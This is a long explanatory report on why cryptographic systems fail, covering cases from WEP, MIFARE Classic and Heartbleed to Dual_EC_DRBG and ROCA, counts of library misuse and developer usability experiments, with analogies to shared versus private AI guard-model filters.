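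To avoid this, a WEP device combines the secret key with a second number that is supposed to change with every packet. But the standard allowed only 24 bits for this number, or about 16.8 million values. A busy base station would use them all in less than half a day. A device that chose values at random would probably repeat one after about 5,000 packets, or a few minutes of traffic. Some network cards restarted from zero each time someone inserted them into a laptop. Manufacturers sold versions with longer secret keys, but these didn't help because the 24-bit limit was part of the standard.

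WEP's protection against tampering was also weak because it relied on CRC-32, a checksum for catching random transmission errors. An attacker could flip chosen bits in an encrypted packet and correct the checksum to match, without knowing the key. In one attack, the attacker changed a packet's destination address so that the base station decrypted the packet and forwarded it to the attacker's computer.

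WEP failed even though it was an open standard, and Borisov and colleagues blamed a lack of specialist knowledge. RC4 and CRC-32 made sense to a network engineer because they were fast and easy to build, but they were dangerous for security. The researchers recommended reusing older designs and submitting new ones to public review.

The number of packets an attacker needed to find a WEP key fell from more than five million in 2001 to hundreds of thousands in 2004 and 85,000 in 2007, according to The Register (2007). Collecting and analysing those 85,000 packets took less than two minutes. The industry had released a replacement, WPA, in 2003, and many existing devices could run it after a software update. Yet Tews, who helped develop the 2007 attack, wrote in *Breaking WEP in less than 60 Seconds* (2007) that WEP was still the most used Wi-Fi protection.

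### MIFARE Classic: a secret cipher in a billion cards

The Dutch company Philips introduced MIFARE Classic, a chip for contactless cards, in 1994. NXP, which took over Philips's chip business, sold more than a billion of them, including for London's Oyster travel card and the doors of many offices. The chip used a cipher called Crypto-1, which the company kept secret.

However, every card contained a copy of the secret design. In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz announced that they had removed the chip's layers one at a time, photographed them under a microscope and worked out much of the cipher from the circuits. The cipher's key had only 48 bits. The card's random number generator had only 16 bits and started from the same state whenever the card received power, so an attacker with good timing could make a card repeat a number. In 2008 a team at Radboud University in the Netherlands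 showed how to recover a key in less than a second after one or two exchanges with a genuine card reader. NXP sued to stop them from publishing, and lost.

The flaws were in the hardware, so an operator had to issue new cards, and often change the readers, to fully repair the system. Transport for London moved Oyster to a different chip around 2010.

Crypto-1's design stayed out of public view for about 13 years, but the transport operators had no way of knowing whether criminals had reverse-engineered it before Nohl and Plötz did. The operators also hadn't designed the cipher themselves. MIFARE Classic was a shared component with a private design, and its popularity made it worth analysing. Among AI products, it most resembles a vendor's hosted filter with an unpublished design. It is much weaker evidence about a filter that one bank builds for its own chatbot.

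### Open competitions: AES and HAWK

In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a public competition to replace DES, its ageing standard cipher. Fifteen designs qualified in August 1998, and a year later NIST reduced them to five, including Schneier's Twofish. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and in November 2001 it published the cipher as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

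The competition gave skilled people a reason to attack each other's work. One entrant was Magenta, a cipher from the German phone company Deutsche Telekom. Other cryptographers found an attack on it at the conference where its designers presented it. If the company had used Magenta only in its own network, it might never have learned of the flaw.

AES has held up for 25 years. The cipher scrambles its input in repeated rounds, ten in the version with a 128-bit key, and researchers measure their progress by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The best known attack on all ten rounds, from 2011, is only about four times faster than trying every key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, sped up the best earlier attacks on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. Even this attack takes about 2⁸⁹ cipher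 operations, according to Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). A million computers each doing a billion operations a second would need almost 20,000 years. The attacker would also have to persuade the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, which would take more than a billion years at the same speed.

The same model did much more damage to HAWK, a digital signature scheme. In 2022, NIST had asked for more signature schemes that would resist quantum computers, which could break most of the schemes now in use. HAWK was one of nine candidates that advanced to the third round in May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). According to Anthropic, HAWK had survived two years of expert review.

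HAWK hides its key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack was possible if someone could find a certain symmetry in the lattice, but they had not shown whether anyone could find it. The model, working with a researcher who was not an expert on lattices, found a usable symmetry after about 60 hours of work that cost roughly $100,000. The attack roughly halves the number of bits of security. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys would restore the lost security but make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. HAWK's designers withdrew it about 17 hours after the attack became public, according to the security company Qtonic Quantum (2026), although Anthropic had told them about the attack in June. NIST's *Round 3 Additional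 Signatures* now lists HAWK as withdrawn.

In one sense public vetting worked, because the attack came before anyone depended on HAWK. Human experts were also close to finding it. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), HAWK's co-designer Léo Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks came very close, and the article adds that a person reached similar results later the same week. But Green points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools, so HAWK's two years of survival were weaker evidence of its security than they had seemed.

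If a model can now find an attack for $100,000 that two years of review missed, other ciphers that have survived review need to be tested again too. This has begun for AES, which the same model worked on for days without getting anywhere near an attack on the full cipher. Many less-studied ciphers have not yet been retested in this way.

### Debian: a local change to a shared library

Debian is a widely used version of Linux that distributes its own package of OpenSSL, the shared cryptographic library. In September 2006 someone changed the package to silence warnings from a memory-checking tool. In *When Private Keys are Public*, Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) explain that the change also stopped OpenSSL from adding unpredictable data to its random number generator.

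The process ID, a number that the operating system gives each running program, was almost the only input that still varied. There were 32,768 possible process IDs, three types of processor and three ways a certain file could affect the result, which allowed 294,912 possible keys of each length. An attacker could generate them all within hours or days, then look up the private key for any of the matching public keys.

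The flaw lasted almost 20 months, until Debian announced it on 13 May 2008. The code was public throughout, but that didn't guarantee a quick report. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) describes how its writer noticed the problem almost a year before the announcement and didn't report it.

Yilek and colleagues checked more than 50,000 web servers daily, starting a few days after the announcement, and found weak keys on 751 of them, about 1.5%. The share was small partly because OpenSSL's original code was sound, so other operating systems had weak keys only if someone had copied them there. Within Debian, keys from GnuPG and GnuTLS, two other cryptographic programs, were also unaffected, according to the official advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008).

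Installing the corrected package left existing weak keys in place, so each server's owner had to generate a new key and usually get a new certificate, the document that ties a key to a website's name. Almost six months later, 30% of the vulnerable servers still had weak keys. Some certificate authorities, the companies that issue these documents, had renewed certificates for the same weak keys.

Some of the keys stayed in use much longer. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) cites a 2013 survey that found them on 31,111 computers that accepted remote logins. For *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* (2024), Böck collected 355,055 keys that organisations used for signing email, and 855 of them had the Debian flaw. The affected domains included Cisco's and Oracle's, and anyone could have forged signed email from them. Böck suspects that many companies set up their keys in 2007 and never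 changed them, as no rule required them to.

Debian took a working component from OpenSSL's developers and broke it with a private change that few outsiders examined. A deployer that retrains a downloaded guard model takes a similar risk and has to test its own version, however many people have tested the original.

### Heartbleed: one missing check

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL itself, so it reached far more systems. The flaw was in Heartbeat, a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends some data and states its length, and the second sends the data back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length against the real one. An attacker could send one byte, state a length of 64,000 and receive that byte followed by almost 64,000 bytes from the server's memory, which could include passwords or the server's private key.

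OpenSSL's developers released the flawed version on 14 March 2012 and the fix on 7 April 2014. News reports often said that two-thirds of websites were vulnerable. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) traced the figure of 66% to Codenomicon, one of the two groups that found the flaw. The figure was the combined market share of Apache and Nginx, two web server programs that commonly use OpenSSL. Many servers running these programs used older versions of OpenSSL without the flaw or had Heartbeat turned off.

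Durumeric and colleagues estimated that the flaw actually affected between 24% and 55% of the sites among the million most popular that offered encrypted connections. For the upper limit, they found that 60% of these sites still supported Heartbeat two days after the announcement, and 91% of those ran server software known to be vulnerable. For the lower limit, they used earlier data on support for newer versions of TLS, which OpenSSL added at the same time as Heartbeat. About 33% of the sites supported these versions, and 73% of those ran vulnerable server software. Only 45% of the million sites offered encryption, so the flaw affected roughly 11% to 25% of the total. It also affected mail servers, printers, firewalls and security cameras.

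The largest sites recovered quickly. At least 44 of the top 100 had been vulnerable, but only five still were after 22 hours, and none after 48. Among the million most popular sites, about 11% of those with encryption were still vulnerable after two days, and 3% after almost two months.

Far fewer operators replaced their keys, even though an attacker might have copied them before the repair. Of the sites still vulnerable after two days, only 10% got a new certificate within a month, and 14% of those kept the old private key, which made the new certificate useless. More careful owners did only somewhat better. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations* (2014) reports that 67% of vulnerable sites with the certificates that require the strictest identity checks had not replaced them weeks later.

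Heartbleed supports both sides of the argument about monoculture. One missing check exposed a large part of the internet, and attacks began within a day of the announcement. But Durumeric and colleagues found no sign of earlier attacks in the network traffic they examined, and one short correction repaired every updated copy. Sites that used other libraries, or Microsoft's server software, mostly escaped because those products didn't share the flaw, which doesn't show that they were safer in general.

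### Dual_EC_DRBG: a standard with a suspected back door

In 2006 NIST published a standard with four random number generators for cryptography. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is infeasible.

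The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step it computes sQ and outputs most of one coordinate of the result. It also computes sP, one coordinate of which becomes the next s. If whoever chose the points P and Q knows a number d for which P = dQ, that person can reconstruct sQ from the output with about 65,000 guesses at the missing bits. Multiplying sQ by d then gives d(sQ) = sP, which contains the next s. With that number, the person can predict everything the generator will produce.

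Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in August 2007. Nobody outside the NSA could tell whether the agency knew d, and the standard stayed in force. NIST did not advise against using the generator until September 2013, after newspapers reported on secret NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and removed it from the standard soon afterwards. Public review had found the problem within about a year, but NIST took another six years to act.

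The number of people exposed is unknown. The security company RSA had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in a library that it sold to other firms, but in a certified version of OpenSSL, a bug stopped the generator from working at all, and apparently no user had noticed. The clearest damage was at Juniper, which used the generator in its firewalls. In 2015 the company found unauthorised code in its products. Researchers worked out that in 2012 an intruder had altered the generator's existing back door by replacing Q with another point, which would let anyone who knew the matching d read customers' private network traffic.

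### ROCA: a private shortcut inside certified chips

The German company Infineon makes security chips for identity cards, laptops and login devices. Many of these chips generate keys for RSA, a public-key system that is secure only if nobody can work out which two large prime numbers the owner multiplied together. A small chip takes a long time to find random primes, so Infineon's software library used a shortcut and built each prime as p = kM + (65537ᵃ mod M), where M is the product of many small primes and only k and a are random. In a 2,048-bit RSA key, each prime has 1,024 bits, but k and a together supply only about 300 bits of randomness.

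Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found the pattern by studying large numbers of public keys, without seeing Infineon's code. In October 2017 they announced an attack, which they named ROCA, that could recover a private key from its public key. The computing time would cost less than $100 for a 1,024-bit key and perhaps $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key. Chips with the flaw had been on sale since at least 2012, and accredited laboratories had certified the library.

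About 750,000 Estonian identity cards, which people used to sign contracts and vote, were vulnerable. The government suspended the cards' certificates in November 2017. The chips could also generate elliptic-curve keys without the shortcut, so cardholders could switch to those keys online and keep their cards. Yubico, which makes login devices, offered to replace some of its products.

ROCA is hard to classify as a failure of either private or shared design, because Infineon developed the shortcut privately but it reached millions of people through other companies that used the same chip. The laboratories' approval was a poor substitute for publishing the formula, which would have let any cryptographer examine it.

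### How easily users can replace what failed

The cases differ less in the seriousness of the flaw than in what users had to replace.

| Case | Time from release to public warning | What users had to replace |
|---|---|---|
| WEP | About 3 years | The protocol, through a software update or new equipment |
| MIFARE Classic | About 13 years | Cards, and often readers |
| Debian's OpenSSL package | 20 months | The package, keys and certificates |
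| Heartbleed | 25 months | The library, and for safety keys and certificates |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | About 1 year | The generator, sometimes just by changing a setting |
| ROCA | At least 5 years | Keys, and in some products the device |

Replacing an algorithm can be harder than any of these repairs, because everyone who exchanges messages has to support the new one. Much of the internet now has to do this. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that tests of their unreleased models had led each company, independently of the other, to mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that internet users rely on. Correcting the code won't remove weaknesses of this kind. The companies named no algorithms, but said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Those standards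 mainly replace public-key algorithms, so the weaknesses are probably in those and not in ciphers such as AES.

The recommended repair is to move quickly to the post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own moves to take several years but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Even companies that know exactly what is wrong may therefore need about six months, whereas the most popular websites repaired Heartbleed in two days.

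Slow replacement also affects what researchers can safely publish. Anthropic released its attack on HAWK in full, with working code, because nobody depended on HAWK. The two companies are keeping the methods behind the December findings secret, since many people will depend on the weak algorithms for months or years. This protects users, but outside cryptographers can't yet check how serious the weaknesses are.

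The situation would be much worse if the replacements didn't exist. NIST began work on them about ten years ago because of the threat from quantum computers, not from AI. The nine signature schemes it advanced in May came from four mathematical families, and PostQuantum's *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) describes this variety as insurance in case one kind of mathematics fails. The variety also meant that HAWK's withdrawal did little harm.

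Being able to switch algorithms has its own dangers. Many protocols let two computers agree on an algorithm at the start of a connection, so an operator can turn off a broken one. But if the old algorithm remains available for older devices, an attacker may be able to trick both sides into using it. Borisov and colleagues warned that attackers can also use a weak option that everyone must support. Switching also can't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded.

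Guard models are easier to replace in some respects, because a deployer has no keys to reissue and doesn't need other companies to switch at the same time. But since no two guard models give the same verdicts, a deployer that switches in an emergency has to choose a new threshold and measure misses and false blocks on its own traffic while the attack continues. It could do most of this work beforehand and keep a second filter ready. That filter will help only if it catches the attack that got past the first, and a deployer has nothing like NIST's separate mathematical families to make that likely.

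## Counts of flaws: in the library or in its use

The failures in the case histories became well known because they were severe, so they don't show whether problems usually start inside a shared library or in the programs that call it. Several research groups have tried to find out by counting flaws. Some used public flaw reports, and others ran automatic checkers over thousands of programs.

### Public records of flaws

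The CVE list is a public catalogue of known software flaws. Lazar, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Why does cryptographic software fail?*, examined the 337 entries from January 2011 to May 2014 labelled "Cryptographic Issues". They removed 68, most of which could only make a program unavailable, and sorted the other 269 by where the mistake was. Of these, 46 (17%) were in cryptographic libraries and 223 (83%) were in applications.

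Lazar and colleagues describe the 83% as misuse of libraries, but in 79 of the 223 cases the programmer hadn't encrypted the data. For example, a website might accept passwords over an unprotected connection. Without these cases, applications still account for 144 of 190 flaws, or 76%. The largest groups are 42 failures to check certificates properly, 35 uses of weak ciphers, and 25 keys written into the program itself, where anyone with a copy can find them. In an AI product, the equivalent of unencrypted data is text that never passes through the filter, such as the contents of a web page, so improving the filter would not help.

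The count gives every flaw the same weight, however many people it affects. One of the 46 library flaws was a single duplicated line in Apple's code, which made iPhones and Macs accept invalid certificates for over a year. Another, in GnuTLS, lasted more than ten years and affected hundreds of software packages. Lazar and colleagues therefore concluded that preventing flaws in protocol libraries would do the most good, although only 39 of the 269 flaws were in such libraries.

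Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021), in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, started from the libraries instead. They collected all 312 CVE entries from 2010 to 2020 for eight open-source libraries, 153 of them for OpenSSL. About 27.2% of the flaws were cryptographic, and another 37.2% were memory errors, such as Heartbleed. Their later study, *Cryptography in the Wild* (2024), covered more libraries and put the cryptographic share at 27.5%, with a further 19.4% for flaws that allowed side-channel attacks, such as timing attacks. Memory errors caused or worsened 48.4% of the flaws in libraries written in C and C++.

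Lazar and colleagues sampled cryptographic flaws in any kind of software, while Blessing and colleagues sampled all types of flaws in cryptographic libraries. The first sample omits Heartbleed because the CVE list classes it as a memory error.

The 17% therefore understates the share of flaws that come from libraries. If only 27% of library flaws are cryptographic, there would be roughly 120 others in addition to the 46 that Lazar and colleagues counted, and libraries would account for about 43% of the total. This estimate is rough because the two groups covered different libraries and defined cryptographic flaws differently. It also leaves out memory errors in the applications, most of which would exist whatever cryptography the applications used.

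Blessing and colleagues also measured how long flaws lasted, from the release of the first affected version to the release of a fix. The median was 4.18 years, based on only 201 flaws in three libraries. The medians for individual libraries ranged from 1.65 years for GnuTLS to 12.43 for Mozilla's NSS. Cryptography probably doesn't explain these long lifetimes, since the median for Ubuntu Linux was similar, at 4.03 years. Users who were slow to install the fix remained exposed for longer.

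Official counts of flaws are a poor guide to which library is safest. After Heartbleed, the OpenBSD project and Google each copied OpenSSL and removed parts of it, creating LibreSSL and BoringSSL. From 2010 to 2020 the CVE list had six entries for LibreSSL and one for BoringSSL. Blessing and colleagues checked 59 flaws that were in OpenSSL when the projects copied it but were found only later. LibreSSL still had 44 of them at its release, and BoringSSL had 35. The low totals therefore reflected what the projects reported more than what was wrong with the code. A copy may also provide little independence from the original, since BoringSSL dropped 70% of the code but kept 59% of these flaws.

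OpenSSL had about 1.2 reported flaws for every thousand lines of code its developers added, compared with 0.4 for Ubuntu Linux. Part of the difference may come from the extra attention OpenSSL received after Heartbleed. Blessing and colleagues take such figures as support for the advice against writing your own cryptography, because even the developers of established libraries find it hard to avoid mistakes. But their sample contains no private cryptography for comparison.

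A more recent analysis, Semgrep's *Crypto is Fine. The Code is Not* (2026), sorts the cryptographic advisories in GitHub's public database by type of flaw. The two most common types were failures to verify a signature properly and the use of broken or risky algorithms. Flaws in the mathematics were a minority. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools, and the text ranks the types without giving totals.

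Semgrep's main example involves a digital signature made of two numbers, r and s. A library checks the signature by computing a value from r, s and the signer's public key, and accepts it if the value equals r. One financial library allowed both r and s to be zero. Both sides of the comparison were then zero for any message, so anyone could forge a signature. Four lines of code fixed this by rejecting numbers outside the permitted range.

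This flaw was in a library, so Semgrep's distinction between mathematics and code is different from the one between libraries and applications. The example also supports using an established library, because someone who writes a new implementation can easily repeat mistakes that the library has already corrected. According to Semgrep, programmers made essentially the same mistakes again in 2026, in other libraries and other languages, without having heard of the original advisory. Lazar and colleagues describe an older case, in which encryption code mishandled characters outside the basic English set in 1996 and again in 2011 and 2012. The standard tests used only basic characters, so they missed the mistake each time.

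### How a sound cipher can leak a pattern

AES encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes, so a program that encrypts anything longer needs a rule, called a mode, for handling several blocks. The simplest mode, ECB, encrypts each block separately with the same key, so identical blocks of the message produce identical encrypted blocks.

Suppose a health app stores the results of four tests, each in a 16-byte field that contains "positive" or "negative" followed by spaces. To encrypt them, the programmer calls `Cipher.getInstance("AES")` in Android's library. This specifies a good cipher but no mode, so the library uses ECB by default. The encrypted file might then contain the blocks X, Y, X, X, where X and Y look random. A thief can't decrypt them, but can see that the first, third and fourth results were the same and the second was different. If the thief learns one result, they can work out the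 other three.

The programmer's own tests are unlikely to expose the problem, because the app encrypts and decrypts every result correctly. Another mode, CBC, hides the pattern by combining each block with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it:

Cᵢ = E(Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁)

Here Pᵢ is a block of the message, Cᵢ is the encrypted block and E is AES with the secret key. The first block has no predecessor, so the program combines it with a random starting value. The programmer has to request this mode by name and use a new starting value for each message. If the starting value never changes, two messages that begin the same way will have encrypted versions that also begin the same way.

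### Automatic checks of applications

In *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013) checked apps for six mistakes, including the use of ECB, fixed keys and fixed starting values. Their tool traced the values that each app passed to Android's cryptographic functions. It successfully analysed 11,748 apps that used these functions, and 10,327 of them (88%) made at least one of these mistakes. ECB was the most common problem. The library used it by default in 5,656 apps, and another 2,000 requested it by name.

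One bookmark manager encrypted users' Google passwords with a fixed key, so the researchers could easily decrypt them. The developer of an open-source password manager repaired its encryption several times over two years. He or she first used ECB with two random bytes in front of each password, which hid repetition only in the first block, then switched to CBC with a fixed starting value, and later to random starting values from a generator that wasn't meant for cryptography.

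Much of the cryptographic misuse in Android apps comes from shared libraries rather than from code the app developers wrote. *Source Attribution of Cryptographic API Misuse in Android Applications* (Muslukhov, Boshmaf and Beznosov, 2018) analysed about 132,000 apps from 2012, 2015 and 2016. In the 2016 apps, 90% of the calls to cryptographic functions came from third-party libraries that developers had added for other purposes. 507 of these libraries introduced misuse into 89.5% of the apps flagged for it, so repairing them could cut the number of flagged apps by about nine-tenths. Similarly, an AI framework that sends text to a guard model in the wrong format could spread that mistake to every deployer that uses the framework.

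Programs also misuse TLS libraries. In *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (2012), Georgiev and colleagues tested non-browser software and found that many programs didn't check certificates properly, which let an attacker pose as the server. The affected software included payment tools from Amazon and PayPal. In one case, a programmer tried to turn on the server name check by setting an option to "true". The library treated this as 1, but the full check required 2. Georgiev and colleagues didn't estimate how common such mistakes were. A 2012 analysis by Fahl and colleagues, cited by Muslukhov and colleagues, found that 8% of 13,500 popular free Android apps misused TLS in ways that attackers could exploit.

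Breaking a rule doesn't always make a program insecure. In *To Fix or Not to Fix*, Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) ran a checker on 936 open-source Java projects, mostly maintained by professionals. The checker found misuse in 185 of the 210 projects that used a cryptographic API, which is 88.1% of those projects but about 20% of all 936.

The researchers then examined a random sample of 157 of the 2,695 findings by hand. In 31 cases they couldn't tell whether the checker was right. They judged that 93 of the other 126 findings (74%) correctly identified a broken rule, but some of those were harmless or hard to avoid. Nine of those involved code unrelated to security, such as a hash function used to detect file changes. Another 13 were deliberate mistakes in test code. In 22 more, the program held a secret as ordinary text, which the design of other software sometimes made unavoidable.

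Wickert and colleagues reported 55 findings to the projects' maintainers and received replies about 22. The maintainers saw no need to act on 15 and fixed one. They may have been too relaxed, since the researchers, using their own model, rated 43% of all the findings as high severity. But Muslukhov and colleagues found that the most popular library in their 2016 sample, which accounted for about 50,000 apps, broke the rules without creating a weakness attackers could exploit. The share of apps that attackers could exploit is therefore probably much lower than the 88% that break a rule.

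### Cheaper checks on shared code

Memory errors play a part in almost half the flaws in C and C++ cryptographic libraries, but they have become much cheaper to rule out. Programmers can do this with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property. Smith (2026) notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that formal verification used to be too expensive for almost everyone. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

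*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes proofs that Anthropic's model Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs and look for crashes. The project turned these tests into statements about every possible input up to a certain size. Claude then proved that the compiled programs would not crash on any of these inputs, and a computer checked the proofs. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

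The proofs cover only 239 test programs, inputs under 64 MB and a model of one type of processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The libraries came from a general collection of open-source software, not specifically from cryptography. A library can accept a forged signature without crashing, so a proof that it never crashes would not reveal the flaw. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such errors rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells verification services, add in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof covers only the model and specification behind it.

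Even so, one proof about a shared library can benefit everyone who uses it, and volunteers or a single company can do the work. Easier proofs also help a company that writes its own code, but that company has to do all the work of specifying the code, proving it correct and updating the proofs. For AI filters, formal proof suits the guardrail code better than the guard model. A programmer could specify that the guardrail must block every message with a score above the threshold, and prove that it does. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful message that would allow a similar proof about the score.

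### The missing denominator

None of these counts compares programmers who use a library with programmers who write their own cryptography. A fair comparison would need the share of each group's programs that have serious flaws. To calculate it, researchers would have to know how many programs each group wrote and search both sets equally hard.

Suppose 10,000 products use a shared library and 30% of them misuse it, while 500 products have their own cipher and 90% of those ciphers are broken. If outsiders examine 10% of the first group and 1% of the second, and find every flaw in the products they examine, they will report about 300 products that misuse the library and four or five with broken ciphers. More than 98% of the reports will concern library users, although products with their own cipher are three times as likely to be flawed.

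The samples make the comparison impossible in different ways.

| Study | Where the sample came from | Home-made cryptography in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Lazar and colleagues | Reported flaws in any software | Possibly some, but with no separate count |
| Blessing and colleagues (2021) | Reported flaws in eight open-source libraries | None |
| Egele and colleagues | Apps that call Android's cryptographic functions | The tool could not assess it |
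| Wickert and colleagues | Java projects that use standard cryptographic interfaces | The checker covered only the standard interfaces |
| Semgrep | Advisories in GitHub's database | Possibly some, but with no separate count |

Egele and colleagues nevertheless wrote that home-made ciphers were most likely less secure than standard ones. This is reasonable, but their data couldn't test it. Private code also gets little outside attention. *DROIDCCT* (2026) points out that the cryptographic code in phones, cars and smart appliances is typically proprietary, so outsiders don't review it.

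Citizen Lab's *WireWatch* (2025) comes closer to supplying the missing figure. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, worked with Princeton researchers to find apps that encrypted network traffic with proprietary systems instead of TLS. According to Lawfare, they examined 1,699 leading apps from Google's Play Store and Xiaomi's Mi Store. Nearly half of the Mi Store apps used proprietary encryption, compared with 3.51% of the Google ones. The researchers then analyzed the nine most popular proprietary systems and found that eight let an eavesdropper decrypt traffic.

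This is better evidence than a list of famous failures, because the researchers chose the systems for their popularity, not for known weaknesses. Eight out of nine is also far higher than the 8% of apps that Fahl and colleagues found misusing TLS. But the comparison is rough, because nine is a small sample, the two studies are more than ten years apart, and one counted encryption systems while the other counted apps. Popular systems may also be better or worse than those a single company uses.

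Writing your own encryption doesn't remove the danger of misuse either. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2022) found that 2,887 of 12,598 Android apps added their own layer of encryption to data they sent or stored. The problems included fixed keys and obsolete ciphers, which are also among the most common mistakes programmers make when using libraries. A programmer who designs a private system has to make the same choices about keys and modes, and can also make new mistakes in the design.

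Counts of failures in AI filters have a similar gap. Anyone can download Llama Guard and publish the prompts that get past it, while an outsider can test Ryt Bank's filter only through the bank's own service. A long list of published jailbreaks for a shared filter is therefore weak evidence that it is worse than a private one. But filters are easier to compare than ciphers, because a deployer can run the same labelled messages through a shared filter and its own filter.

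## Experiments with developers: can a better interface prevent misuse

Counts of flaws show that programmers often misuse cryptographic libraries, but not how much of the misuse the libraries cause. Programmers usually choose their own library, so one with many misuses may simply attract more beginners. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning libraries at random and giving everyone the same tasks.

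In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Acar, Backes and colleagues asked 256 Python developers to write code for an imaginary app whose users collect evidence of pollution and human trafficking in dangerous places. Some had to create a secret key, store it in a password-protected file and use it to encrypt text. Others did similar tasks with public-key encryption and also had to validate a certificate. The researchers checked whether each solution worked and, if it did, whether it was secure. They counted a solution as insecure if it contained even one mistake, such as using the ECB encryption mode.

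About 64% of the solutions worked. Developers did best at encrypting text with a secret key, where 85.2% of solutions worked and 70.1% of those were secure. They did worst at validating certificates, where 22.4% of solutions worked and none were secure. Across all tasks, 78 of the 396 working solutions (19.7%) were insecure even though the developer believed they were secure.

### Simple interfaces and good documentation

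Three of the five libraries had simplified interfaces that made many technical choices for the programmer. The libraries also differed in the quality of their documentation, so the results give a rough idea of how much the interface and the documentation each matter. The table compares the other libraries with PyCrypto, the most popular one, on the secret-key tasks. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure.

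| Library | Interface | Documentation | Odds that a solution works | Odds that a working solution is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | Complex | Fairly good, but with insecure examples | 1 | 1 |
| M2Crypto | Complex | Poor | 0.26 | 2.2 |
| cryptography.io | Simplified | Good | 1.7 | 19.3 |
| PyNaCl | Simplified | Good | 1.6 | 11.3 |
| Keyczar | Simplified | Poor | 0.10 | 24.5 |

The figures of 1.6, 1.7 and 2.2 are too uncertain to distinguish from 1. The others suggest that documentation mainly affects whether code works, while a simple interface mainly affects whether it is secure. With Keyczar, for example, 18 of the 23 working solutions were secure, but users had attempted about 90 tasks. Acar and colleagues warn that developers who give up on such a library may switch to an easier, less secure one.

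Keyczar's security score may also be too high, because the participants who finished may have been more skilled. Only 26 of the 136 people who agreed to try the secret-key tasks with Keyczar completed them, compared with 48 of 136 for PyCrypto. The experiment also compared whole libraries and didn't vary interface and documentation separately.

The cryptography.io library allows a closer comparison because it has both a simple layer and a low-level layer. The simple layer was enough for most of the secret-key work, but the public-key tasks required the low-level one. On those tasks, the library's large security advantage over PyCrypto almost disappeared. The tasks themselves also differed, but the result is consistent with the simple layer being the source of the advantage.

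Documentation can also affect security, especially when it leads people to look elsewhere for help. PyCrypto and M2Crypto both let programmers choose an encryption algorithm. Eleven PyCrypto users protected their stored keys with DES, the old standard that AES replaced, and nine of them cited specific blog posts or answers on the programming forum Stack Overflow. No M2Crypto user chose a weak algorithm. The top search results for PyCrypto contained examples with DES, while those for M2Crypto used AES.

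Simplified libraries led to insecure code when they lacked a function that developers needed. PyNaCl had no function for turning a password into a key, so its users wrote their own, and 17 of their solutions to the secret-key storage task derived the key insecurely.

### Warnings and required choices

A library can also warn programmers about mistakes without changing its interface. Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, added warnings to PyCrypto and tested them on 53 developers. When a program used a weak algorithm, the library printed the line of code responsible, the risk and a safer replacement. Developers fixed the problem in 8 of the 11 cases where a warning appeared. In a control group without warnings, 1 of 22 comparable cases ended up secure.

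The effect is large, but the experiment was small, and 78% of those assigned to the version with warnings dropped out, as did 55% of the control group. Few of the people who dropped out had seen a warning, so the warnings probably didn't drive them away. Warnings appeared in only half of the insecure cases in the warning group, because Gorski and colleagues hadn't written warnings for some mistakes, such as fixed starting values.

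Warnings and a simple interface can't help a programmer who never calls the library. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, hired 43 freelancers to build a registration page for what they presented as a real company. They excluded one freelancer who suspected a study from the analysis. Of the 21 freelancers who were asked to store passwords securely, 13 protected them in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 who were not asked.

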